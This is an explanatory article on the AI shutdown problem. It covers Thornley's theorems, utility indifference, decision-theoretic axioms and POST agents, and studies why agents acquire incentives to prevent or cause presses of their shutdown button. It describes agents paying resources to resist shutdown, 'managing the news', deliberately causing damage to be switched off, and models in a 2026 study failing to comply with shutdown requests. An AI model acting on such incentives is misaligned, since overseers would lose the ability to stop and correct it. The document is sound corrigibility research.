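# Shutdown incentives in agents that do not maximize expected utility

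## The shutdown button, the three theorems and expected utility

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable artificial agent that lets people switch it off. It is part of the study of corrigibility, the property of tolerating or helping outside attempts at correction. A game-playing program such as DeepMind's MuZero does not pose this problem, because it does not know about its off switch and cannot interfere with it. The problem arises once an agent understands its situation and can act in the wider world. Most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, which gives it a reason to stop people from turning it off.

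Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the shutdown problem its standard form. They considered agents that maximize expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and taking the action with the largest total. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, restated the task as building an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He then proved three theorems which suggest that useful agents will often try to prevent or cause a press, even when this somewhat hinders their other goals. The theorems rest on weaker conditions than expected utility maximization, so they also apply to agents that choose under risk in other ways, provided those agents meet the conditions.

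Current systems mostly stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and ran 63,000 such tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repair tasks, 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers, and 3.6% on command-line tasks, where the least compliant model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed in 11.7%. Some models carried on even after verifying the request's signature. The tests covered only what models do after a request arrives, whereas Thornley's theorems concern what an agent does beforehand, while it can still change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed.

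### The problem as first posed

In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function, which may contain mistakes, for the agent's normal work and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function that makes the agent shut down when the button is pressed and gives it no incentive to prevent or cause a press. Any subagents the agent builds should also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise the agent should maximize the normal function.

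The obvious combination counts the normal function if no press comes and the shutdown function if one does. It fails for a reason that is plain arithmetic. Let c be the value the agent gets from shutting down after a press, and q the chance of no press if the agent does nothing special. Suppose some manipulative action raises that chance by δ, at a price: it lowers the value of carrying on by χ, to v. The agent takes the manipulative action whenever

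δ(v − c) > qχ.

The left side is the gain from carrying on in cases where the button would otherwise have been pressed, and the right side is the loss in cases where the agent would have carried on anyway. If the programmers set c low enough, the inequality holds however large that loss is. If they set c too high, a mirror-image argument shows that the agent will accept a loss to cause a press. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the same reasoning applies outside shutdown. A gambler with an even chance of $100 or $10 has an expected $55, and does well to swap this for a three-in-four chance of $90 and otherwise $10, which has an expected value of $70, because the better odds more than make up for the smaller top prize.

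Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that wants its shutdown button pressed, but cannot reach the button itself, might do deliberate damage so that its programmers press it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, nevertheless drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage people to stop it. Both can be right about the cases they have in mind, because the danger depends largely on why the agent favours shutdown. An agent that simply scores shutdown above carrying on has no reason to limit itself to benign ways of bringing it about.

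Setting the two values equal removes the incentive in the simplest version of the model. Stuart Armstrong's more general method, utility indifference, adds a correction to the shutdown value so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues found two faults in this method. First, the correction compensates the agent for any loss it would suffer if the button were pressed, so an agent writing control software for heavy machinery would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. Second, the agent acts as if the button will never be pressed, which leads it to "manage the news" by arranging for a press when the outcome is bad. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It will build an arm that presses the button on tails, because it then treats heads as certain and its expected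 utility rises from 5 to 10.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the negative result. It proves that no agent that maximizes the discounted sum of a single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 criteria across a class of environments that include an off action and a way to tamper with rewards. Soares and colleagues acknowledged that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximization altogether, though they had no clear idea what could replace it. Thornley's theorems are directly relevant to whether abandoning it could help.

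### Shutdown-influencing states

Thornley's framework resembles the Markov decision processes of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. A full history of states and actions is a trajectory. The agent is unsure what will follow from an action, so each action gives it a lottery, which is a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each. These probabilities are the agent's beliefs and may be wrong.

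The agent also has preferences over lotteries, or at least behaves as if it does. It weakly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but does not weakly prefer Y to X, and "prefers" on its own means "strictly prefers". The agent is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other, and has what Thornley calls a preferential gap if it weakly prefers neither. Slightly improving one of the two options always turns indifference into a preference for the improved option, but may leave a preferential gap in place. Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an action if it prefers another available action.

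A shutdown-influencing state is a situation where the agent can change nothing except the chance of a press at the next step. It has three actions:

- Prevent: try to stop the press. The chance of a press is then f.
- Leave: leave the button alone, under full human control. The chance is g.
- Cause: try to bring the press about. The chance is h.

The three chances satisfy f < g < h. After a press, the agent shuts down at once and gets the pressed lottery, P. Without a press, it carries on and gets the unpressed lottery, U. The agent's choice changes only the chance of a press, so in this setting manipulation (choosing Prevent or Cause instead of Leave) makes neither lottery worse. Thornley grants that this is unrealistic, and the Third Theorem separately covers manipulation that does make outcomes worse.

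### The First Theorem

The First Theorem connects what the agent would like to happen to the button with what it does about it. An agent that meets six conditions and prefers U to P will reliably choose Prevent. An agent that meets them and prefers P to U will reliably choose Cause. The conditions are:

- *Option Set Independence.* The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
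- *Backward Induction.* The agent thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would choose, or get without choosing, after each action, and works out from this which lottery each action gives it.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* The agent does not care in itself whether it tried to manipulate the button. It may still care a great deal whether a press comes.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*, or the shifting condition for short. Moving probability between equally good parts of a lottery leaves its value unchanged. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it is also indifferent between a lottery with 10% X, 40% Y and 50% Z and one with 30% X, 20% Y and 50% Z.
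- *Transitivity.* If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- *Better Chances.* The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, and a lower chance of Y, to the reverse. In symbols, for any probabilities p > q, it prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y.

Strictly speaking, there are three pressed lotteries, one for each action, because a trajectory includes the agent's own past actions. A press after Prevent therefore belongs to a different trajectory from a press after Leave. The proof first applies Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, which says that the agent is indifferent between any two trajectories that differ only in which of these actions it took. The shifting condition extends this indifference from trajectories to lotteries, so the agent is indifferent among the three pressed lotteries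 and among the three unpressed ones. By Transitivity, if it prefers U to P after one of the actions, it does so after all of them.

What remains is short. By Backward Induction, the agent sees its options as three mixtures of the same two ingredients:

- Prevent gives fP + (1 − f)U
- Leave gives gP + (1 − g)U
- Cause gives hP + (1 − h)U

Suppose the agent prefers U to P. Since f is the smallest of the three chances, Prevent gives the highest chance of U, so by Better Chances the agent prefers Prevent to both Leave and Cause. By Option Set Independence, it keeps these preferences when all three actions are available. If it never picks an action it ranks below another available one, it must pick Prevent. If it instead prefers P to U, the same reasoning shows that it must pick Cause.

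The argument needs only the slightest preference for U over P and the slightest difference between f and g. Because Better Chances is an "if and only if" condition, an agent with no preference between U and P also has no preference among the three actions, and the theorem does not predict which one it takes.

Thornley regards Better Chances as close to a precondition of sensible action under uncertainty, and the proof depends heavily on it. Thorstad's restatement of the theorem replaces it with a weaker principle, which he calls Monotonicity. Under this principle, an agent that weakly prefers X to Y also weakly prefers the higher chance of X. Such an agent could prefer U to P and still be indifferent between Prevent, Leave and Cause. It would not follow that the agent reliably chooses Prevent, so the theorem needs Thornley's version.

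An agent without Backward Induction would not look even one step ahead, and it is hard to see how it would be useful. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is a more natural condition to give up, though Thornley doubts that training could produce an aversion to manipulation general and strong enough to rely on. Agents built on utility indifference violate Option Set Independence. Thorstad accepts most of the conditions for the sake of argument but objects that the setting leaves out human requests to shut down, which could change what the agent believes about the value of continuing.

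### The Second and Third Theorems

The First Theorem assumes that the agent has a preference between U and P, so it would seldom apply if useful agents seldom had such preferences. The Second Theorem concerns how common these preferences must be. It introduces a condition called Completeness, which requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Completeness rules out preferential gaps.

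The theorem concerns an agent that satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence and has no preference between two lotteries X and Y. It states that if the agent prefers some lottery to X, it also prefers that lottery to Y, and if it prefers X to some lottery, it also prefers Y to that lottery. The same holds with X and Y exchanged. To prove this, note that Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y. By Transitivity, if an agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it prefers anything better than one to the other.

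Thornley shows why this matters with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its trajectory is either short, because it is shut down early, or long, and in both cases it can discover from 0 to 5 facts. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least among trajectories of the same length. There are six short trajectories and six long ones, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory.

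The agent can lack a preference in at most six of those 36 pairs. Suppose it is indifferent between a short trajectory with 4 facts and a long one with 2. It prefers a long trajectory with 3 facts to the long one with 2, so it must also prefer the long one with 3 to the short one with 4. By the same reasoning, every other long trajectory is either better or worse than the short one. Each short trajectory can therefore tie with at most one long trajectory, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30 pairs.

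Thornley admits that a real agent would be less precise than the one in the example. A useful fact-finder need only prefer more facts in general. The step from the example to the First Theorem also falls short of a proof, because the 36 pairs consist of single trajectories, while an agent at its button usually chooses between mixtures of uncertain prospects. Still, the direction of the argument seems right, because the more finely an agent discriminates between better and worse work, the fewer exact ties it can have between stopping and going on, as long as it has no gaps in its preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes to give up Completeness and train agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

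The Third Theorem covers cases where interfering with the button takes time, energy or computing power, as it does in practice. Thornley argues that an agent patient enough to be useful will often still find interference worthwhile, so the resources it takes can't be relied on to deter the agent.

To state the theorem, Thornley assigns a number to how far the agent achieves its goals at each time step, and writes a trajectory as a row of these numbers, ending with the word "shutdown" if the button is pressed. This notation is legitimate because of a condition called Pareto Indifference, which says that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories that have the same numbers at every step and the same time of shutdown. A patient agent will in some cases accept a loss now for a large enough gain later, and will refuse a gain now if it brings a large enough loss later.

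Two trajectories can be identical up to some later step, where one continues and the other ends in shutdown. By Completeness, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. A patient agent prefers continuing after a worthwhile early sacrifice to continuing without it. So if it finds continuing at least as good as shutdown, it will make that sacrifice to avoid a later press of the shutdown button. If it finds shutdown at least as good as continuing, it prefers shutdown to continuing after a bad trade, in which it takes an early gain and suffers for it later. It will then forgo the early gain to bring about the press. An indifferent agent will do either. More patience allows larger sacrifices.

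The fact-finding agent again supplies the numbers. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, a modest degree of patience. Suppose also that it does not care whether it shuts down right away or first lives through one more step in which it discovers nothing. Now compare three trajectories:

- no facts at step one, 101 facts at step two, then shutdown
- 50 facts at step one, none at step two, then shutdown
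- 50 facts at step one, then shutdown at step two

The agent prefers the 101 facts to the 50 facts followed by an empty step, and it is indifferent between the 50 facts with the empty step and the 50 facts without it. By Transitivity, it prefers the 101 facts to the 50 facts with immediate shutdown. To prevent shutdown, it will therefore use all the resources that would have brought it 50 facts. The example depends on an empty step being neither good nor bad. An agent that disliked or valued empty steps would use a different amount of resources, but its patience would still give it reasons to use some.

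The theorems draw on different conditions:

| Condition | First Theorem | Second Theorem | Third Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | yes | yes | yes |
| Transitivity | yes | yes | yes |
| Backward Induction | yes | no | no |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | yes | no | no |
| Shifting condition | yes | no | no |
| Better Chances | yes | no | no |
| Completeness | no | yes | yes |
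| Pareto Indifference | no | no | yes |
| Patience | no | no | yes |

The First Theorem does not assume Completeness, so it applies to an agent with any number of gaps elsewhere in its preferences, as long as the agent has a preference between the particular U and P it faces. None of the theorems lists continuity or independence, the other two assumptions in the standard argument for expected utility.

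### Expected utility and its axioms

Write u(O) for the utility of an outcome O, a number that measures how much the agent values it. If a lottery L gives outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

An agent maximizes expected utility if it always ranks lotteries by this sum, whether or not it does the calculation. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if utilities can be assigned so that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the theorem and the debates around it.

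Completeness and Transitivity are two of the four axioms. Under the third, continuity, no outcome is so good or so bad that an arbitrarily small chance of it outweighs everything else. Many people balk at this when the bad outcome is their own death and the prize is $10, yet the same people will cross a street, at a small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill. Under the fourth, independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers, because whatever two options have in common should not affect the comparison. Thorstad describes the shifting condition as a weakened form of independence.

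The utilities in the theorem have no natural zero or unit, so adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change any choice. The agent's preferences do determine the relative sizes of the differences between utilities. If an agent is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a gamble with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

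Independence is the most criticized axiom, usually because of a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
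| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 because it guarantees $2,400, and a slightly larger prize hardly seems worth the risk of getting nothing. Many of the same people prefer Lottery 3 to Lottery 4. They will probably get nothing either way, so they accept a chance of getting nothing that is one percentage point higher for a larger prize if they win.

No assignment of utilities fits both choices. Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options in each pair, so they cancel out. The first preference then implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second implies that it is smaller. Some decision theorists conclude that people are making a mistake. Others think the choices are reasonable and reject independence because it doesn't allow for the special appeal of a sure thing. This second view motivates much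 of the interest in alternatives to expected utility.

An agent that maximizes expected utility satisfies every condition of the First Theorem that concerns how it ranks lotteries. It assigns each lottery a number that depends on nothing but the lottery, which gives Option Set Independence and Transitivity. The shifting condition holds because the formula merely adds up utilities weighted by probability, and moving weight between parts with equal averages leaves the sum alone. Better Chances follows from one line of algebra:

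EU(pX + (1 − p)Y) − EU(qX + (1 − q)Y) = (p − q)(EU(X) − EU(Y)).

When p is greater than q, the left side is positive exactly when X has the higher expected utility. The formula does not imply Backward Induction, which is an assumption about whether the agent looks ahead, or Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, which is an assumption about what the agent values.

### A test lottery and two test states

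A small example allows decision rules to be compared on equal terms. Suppose the pressed lottery P, in which the agent shuts down, is worth 0 for certain. The unpressed lottery U, in which it carries on, is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The example includes an outcome worse than shutdown because, if carrying on were always better, almost any rule that favours better results would choose Prevent, and the example would not show how the rules differ.

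For an agent that maximizes expected utility, U is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. This agent prefers U to P, so by the First Theorem it should choose Prevent in any shutdown-influencing state, provided that it also looks ahead and does not care about manipulation as such. In the first of two test states, the button has a 10% chance of being pressed after Prevent, 50% after Leave and 90% after Cause. In the second, the chances are 50%, 70% and 100%.

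| | Chance of a press | Chance of +10 | Chance of 0 | Chance of −10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state: Prevent | 10% | 72% | 10% | 18% | 5.4 |
| First state: Leave | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.0 |
| First state: Cause | 90% | 8% | 90% | 2% | 0.6 |
| Second state: Prevent | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Second state: Leave | 70% | 24% | 70% | 6% | 1.8 |
| Second state: Cause | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.0 |

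The expected utility of each action is 6 times the chance of no press, so it falls steadily as a press becomes more likely. The agent chooses Prevent in both states.

In the second state, unlike the first, Cause makes the outcome certain. That makes no difference to this agent, which gives a sure 0 no extra value for being certain. People who choose as Allais described do seem to give certainty extra value, and a rule that accommodates their choices might treat the two states differently.

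We can use the same figures to calculate how much utility the agent would give up to manipulate the button. In the first state, Prevent is worth 2.4 more than Leave, so the agent would still manipulate the button if doing so lowered the utility of every outcome by any amount less than 2.4. In the second state, the limit is 1.2, because Prevent lowers the chance of a press by only 20 percentage points, compared with 40 in the first.

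## What the theorems' conditions require of an agent's attitude to risk

Only two of the First Theorem's six conditions, Better Chances and the shifting condition, concern how an agent weighs probabilities against values. Both are related to independence, the axiom that Allais's choices violate. If together they amounted to full independence, the theorem would cover few agents beyond those that maximize expected utility. Thorstad notes that some philosophers, such as Lara Buchak, reject independence, but he does not challenge the shifting condition himself. This leaves open how much the two conditions require and how much of that the proof relies on.

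### Better Chances and betweenness

Economists have looked for decision rules that fit Allais's choices while keeping much of the structure of expected utility. One approach weakens independence to a condition called betweenness. If an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it ranks every mixture of them below X and above Y. If it is indifferent between X and Y, it is also indifferent between them and all their mixtures. In *A Generalization of the Quasilinear Mean*, Chew (1983) developed weighted utility, one such rule. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, Dekel (1986) described the whole class of these rules by replacing independence with betweenness.

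For an agent that satisfies Completeness, Better Chances over all lotteries is equivalent to betweenness. To derive betweenness from Better Chances, suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and let M be any mixture of them. X gives a higher chance of X than M does, and M gives a higher chance of X than Y does, so the agent prefers X to M and M to Y. Now suppose the agent is indifferent between X and Y. Better Chances is an "if and only if" condition, so the agent cannot prefer a higher chance of X. The same argument with X and Y exchanged shows that it cannot prefer a lower chance of X. Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so the agent must be indifferent among all the mixtures.

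The other direction takes two applications of betweenness. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y. Mixture M gives a 60% chance of X and mixture N gives a 30% chance, with Y otherwise. By betweenness, the agent prefers M to Y. N is a half-and-half mixture of M and Y, so by betweenness the agent also prefers M to N. The same steps work whenever M gives X with probability p and N gives X with a lower probability q, since N is then a mixture that gives M with probability q/p and Y otherwise. By the same reasoning, an agent with no preference between X and Y is indifferent between M and N, and an agent that prefers Y to X prefers N to M.

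The difference between betweenness and independence is easier to see in a triangle with one outcome at each corner, where each point inside is a lottery over the three outcomes. The mixtures of two lotteries lie on the straight line between them, so under betweenness, lotteries that the agent ranks equally form straight lines. These lines can fan out under betweenness alone, but they are parallel if the agent maximizes expected utility, as Chew and Epstein (1989) explain.

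A person can choose as Allais described and still satisfy Better Chances. Let G be the gamble on tickets 1 to 34 alone, which pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing. Lottery 1 is then a 34% chance of G and a 66% chance of $2,400, while Lottery 2 is $2,400 for certain. By betweenness, someone who prefers Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 must also prefer a sure $2,400 to G. Lottery 3 is a 34% chance of G and otherwise nothing, and Lottery 4 is a 34% chance of $2,400 and otherwise nothing. Because both lotteries mix in a third outcome, $0, betweenness does not require someone who prefers $2,400 to G to prefer Lottery 4 to Lottery 3.

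Some people violate betweenness, and Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, cite experimental evidence of this as one reason to weaken the axiom further. The experiments suggest that a decision-maker can be broadly competent without always satisfying Better Chances, but they don't refute Thornley's view that the condition is close to a precondition of sensible action, since people may be making mistakes.

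### The shifting condition and substitution

The shifting condition is more demanding. The proof of the First Theorem uses it to treat the pressed lotteries after Prevent and Leave as equally good. These two lotteries have no trajectories in common, so all the probability has to move from one set of trajectories to the other. If the condition permits such complete moves, it is in effect an axiom called substitution: if an agent is indifferent between X and Y, it is also indifferent between

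pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z

for any lottery Z and any probability p. In his 2025 paper, Thornley himself states the condition in this form, though only for X and Y that give the same chances of each trajectory length. He describes it there as a weak variant of independence.

Substitution concerns only lotteries between which the agent is indifferent, which makes it look much weaker than independence. In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor showed that it is strong enough to yield expected utility. Qin and Shubik (2015), in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, restate their theorem, which makes three assumptions:

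- The agent's preferences satisfy Completeness and Transitivity.
- They are continuous. If the agent finds mixtures of X and Y at least as good as Z, and the proportions of these mixtures approach some limit, it also finds the mixture at the limit at least as good. The same holds with "at most as good".
- Substitution holds for half-and-half mixtures.

Under these assumptions, the agent's preferences fit a utility function that gives every mixture the probability-weighted average of its parts' utilities. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, derives the expected utility formula from this for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. The third lottery in the substitution axiom is essential because an axiom that covered only mixtures of X and Y with each other would be part of betweenness, which is compatible with Allais's choices.

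The choices Allais described are not compatible with substitution. If someone makes these choices, we can raise the top prize in G until they are indifferent between the improved gamble and $2,400. Substitution then requires them to be indifferent between a 34% chance of the improved gamble and a 34% chance of $2,400, with nothing otherwise. But they already preferred a 34% chance of the original gamble (Lottery 3) to a 34% chance of $2,400 (Lottery 4), so they would also prefer a 34% chance of the improved gamble.

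Thornley's wording is slightly narrower than substitution, because he allows probability to move only between what he calls sublotteries. A sublottery keeps some of a lottery's trajectories and scales up their probabilities in proportion until they add up to 1. His worked example also leaves some probability on both X and Y. If the condition allowed only such partial moves, the agent would be indifferent among all mixtures that give both X and Y some probability, but its ranking might jump when the probability of either reached zero. Continuity rules out such a jump, so a continuous agent that is indifferent to partial moves is also indifferent to complete ones.

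Overlapping outcomes create a further difficulty. In Lottery 3, both ticket 1 and tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. If this is a single outcome, the sublottery that contains $0 and $2,500 is the whole of Lottery 3, with chances of 67% and 33%. The gamble G is then not a sublottery, so the condition does not apply to it. But under Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, every trajectory at a shutdown button has equally good duplicates that differ only in the action taken. Moving some of the overlapping probability to a duplicate separates the two parts, so the substitution can go ahead. The narrower wording therefore makes no difference for lotteries over the trajectories that matter at the button.

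A complete and continuous agent that meets the First Theorem's conditions for all lotteries thus maximizes expected utility. Better Chances adds no further requirement for such an agent, because it follows from expected utility maximization. An agent that meets the conditions for all lotteries but does not maximize expected utility must lack continuity, for example by ranking some goals absolutely above others, or have preferential gaps.

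Agents with gaps may still treat risk much as expected utility maximizers do. Denti mentions a result by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, who studied agents that have several utility functions and weakly prefer X to Y when every function gives X at least as high an expected utility. Suppose an agent has two such functions, which differ only in the value of the test lottery's bad outcome, −10 on the first and −50 on the second. The expected utility of U is then 6 on the first function and −2 on the second. Since shutting down is worth 0 on both, the agent has a gap between U and P, and the First Theorem does not apply. If the top prize rises from 10 to 13, the expected utilities of U become 8.4 and 0.4. Both functions now rank U above shutting down, so both give a higher expected utility to a lower chance of a press, and the agent chooses Prevent.

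### How much of this the proof uses

The proof uses only a small part of what the two conditions require. It uses the shifting condition to replace trajectories with equally good ones that differ only in the action taken at the button, while the probabilities stay the same. Any rule that evaluates a lottery only by the value and probability of its outcomes allows this replacement. An agent can violate substitution as in the Allais paradox and still allow it, because the replacement never exchanges a gamble for a sure thing.

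Similarly, the proof applies Better Chances only to the lotteries U and P, at the press chances f, g and h, so an agent may violate betweenness everywhere else. For an agent that assigns a value to each lottery, let V(r) be the value of getting P with probability r and U otherwise. The agent's three options are worth V(f), V(g) and V(h), so its choice depends only on how V changes as a press becomes more likely.

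| V(r) as the chance of a press rises | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
| falls throughout | Prevent |
| rises throughout | Cause |
| stays the same | no preference |
| rises, then falls | Leave, if the peak is close enough to g; otherwise Prevent or Cause |
| falls, then rises | Prevent or Cause, never Leave |

Under expected utility, V is linear in r, and for the test lottery it equals 6(1 − r). Under betweenness, V can curve, but it must fall throughout, rise throughout or stay constant. If an agent violates betweenness, V may have a peak or a trough.

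A peak may protect the button, since an agent that likes some uncertainty about a press could find that Leave offers the best mixture. A trough can give an agent an incentive to manipulate the button. An agent might be indifferent between U and P but dislike any mixture of them, and dislike an even mixture most. If Better Chances held, this agent's indifference between U and P would leave it with no preference among the three actions. Because the condition fails, the agent chooses Cause in the second test state, where only that action removes the uncertainty. Making an agent indifferent between stopping and continuing therefore removes its incentive to manipulate the button only if its attitude to mixtures is also suitable.

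### When dominance settles the matter

An agent's attitude to risk makes no difference if every outcome in U is better than every outcome in P. Any rule that strictly respects stochastic dominance then chooses Prevent, whether or not it satisfies Better Chances. This result requires that the agent can rank the outcomes themselves, and it still relies on the First Theorem's assumptions about looking ahead, manipulation and the other available options.

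To prove it, pick any level of value v. Let A(v) be the chance that U reaches at least that level, and B(v) the chance that P does. An action with press chance r reaches the level with probability (1 − r)A(v) + rB(v). Prevent therefore beats Leave at level v by

(g − f)(A(v) − B(v)).

The difference is never negative, because A(v) is 1 at every level up to the worst outcome in U and B(v) is 0 at every higher level. The difference is positive at the level of that worst outcome, where A(v) is 1 and B(v) is 0. Prevent therefore dominates Leave, and the same calculation with h in place of g shows that Prevent also dominates Cause.

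The formula also shows that a weaker assumption is enough: U must dominate P, but some outcomes in U can be worse than some in P. If P dominates U instead, the agent chooses Cause. U dominates P, for example, when a fact-finding agent counts its discoveries and never loses any. If the agent has 4 facts, it keeps them whether or not it shuts down now, but it may find a fifth if it carries on. Carrying on therefore dominates stopping, and the agent chooses Prevent however cautious it is.

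This argument does not cover the test lottery, because continuing may be worse than shutting down. In the first test state, the chance of getting 0 or better is 82% after Prevent, 90% after Leave and 98% after Cause. The chance of getting +10 is 72%, 40% and 8%, respectively. Prevent is therefore better for an agent that cares mainly about the top prize, and Cause is better for one that cares mainly about avoiding a loss.

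If Prevent lowers the outcomes even slightly, the choice can again depend on the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the bad outcome of the test lottery is +2 instead of −10, so that U dominates P, and Prevent lowers every outcome by 1. In the first test state, Prevent now carries a 10% chance of −1, whereas Leave never yields less than 0. Neither action dominates the other. An agent that maximizes expected utility still chooses Prevent, which is worth 6.56 compared with 4.2 for Leave, but an agent that considers only the worst possible outcome prefers Leave.

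### Why the Second and Third Theorems hardly depend on risk

Neither of the other theorems uses Better Chances or the shifting condition. The Second Theorem applies to lotteries, but its proof only links one comparison to the next and never forms a mixture. Its main illustration compares trajectories that are certain, so there are no probabilities to weigh. An agent that maximizes expected utility and an extremely cautious agent therefore make the same comparisons if they rank the trajectories the same way. Both have a preference in at least 30 of the fact-finding agent's 36 pairs.

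The Third Theorem also compares trajectories that involve no uncertainty: a sacrifice followed by continued operation, and no sacrifice followed by shutdown. Its conclusion applies to any agent that meets its conditions for such trajectories, however the agent behaves under uncertainty. Changing an agent's attitude to risk therefore does not avoid either theorem unless the agent's decision rule also violates Transitivity or Option Set Independence, as rules based on regret can.

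Risk matters again once the agent has to act on these preferences, because interfering with the button may fail. In the Third Theorem's example, the agent gives up 50 facts at the first step to get 101 at the second. Suppose that, despite the interference, there is a chance r that its button will be pressed before it gets them. The agent then chooses between 50 facts for certain and a gamble that yields 101 facts with probability 1 − r and none otherwise. An agent that maximizes the expected number of facts takes the gamble if r is below about 50%, while one that considers only the worst case refuses it unless success is certain. Both agents prefer 101 facts to 50, as the theorem requires, but they differ in how reliable the interference must be before they attempt it.

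### Giving up Completeness instead

The Second and Third Theorems both assume Completeness, which Thornley's 2025 proposal drops. Under this proposal, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent has preferences only between trajectories in which it shuts down after the same number of steps. On Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In the earlier example with two utility functions, a larger prize closed the gap between U and P. For a POST agent, no improvement can close the gap when the lengths differ.

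Pressing the button shortens the trajectory, so a POST agent has no preference between U and P, and the First Theorem does not predict manipulation. However, if the agent gives up nothing by manipulating the button, Better Chances implies that it also has no preference among Prevent, Leave and Cause, so it may still pick Prevent at random.

Thornley's solution depends on the agent having to give something up to manipulate the outcome. He expects a competent agent not to give anything up to shift probability between options when it has no preference between them. For example, someone who lacks a preference among the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel will not bribe the seller to bias the spin. From this he derives a condition called Neutrality. If two lotteries make the same trajectory lengths possible, and one is at least as good as the other given each length and better given some length,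 the agent chooses that one.

In one of his examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

| | Early shutdown | Later shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because Allow yields one more paperclip given either length.

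The same reasoning applies to the test lottery if we treat U as having a single length. Suppose that in the first test state either kind of manipulation lowers every outcome by 1. Leave is then better whether or not the button is pressed, so a neutral agent chooses it, and would do so however small the reduction. This result requires only that the agent prefer a lottery to the same lottery with every prize reduced, not that it maximize expected utility.

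The second test state is harder because Cause makes a press certain, which rules out the longer length. Thornley's agents have preferences only between lotteries that make the same lengths possible. The agent therefore has no preference between Leave and Cause, even if Cause requires a sacrifice, and may choose either. Thornley answers that a competent agent never treats a length as impossible, because if it did, no later evidence could change its mind. If the chance of a press after Cause were 99.9% instead of 100%, Neutrality would apply again and the agent would choose Leave.

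Thornley makes stronger assumptions about risk when he argues that POST agents can be useful. Neutrality often does not rank the agent's options, for example when an investment pays off only if the agent runs for long enough. He therefore derives a further condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up the expected utility it would get given each possible length of run and ignores how likely each length is. To derive it, he assumes that the agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when it compares lotteries of a single length, and that it satisfies the restricted form of substitution across lengths.

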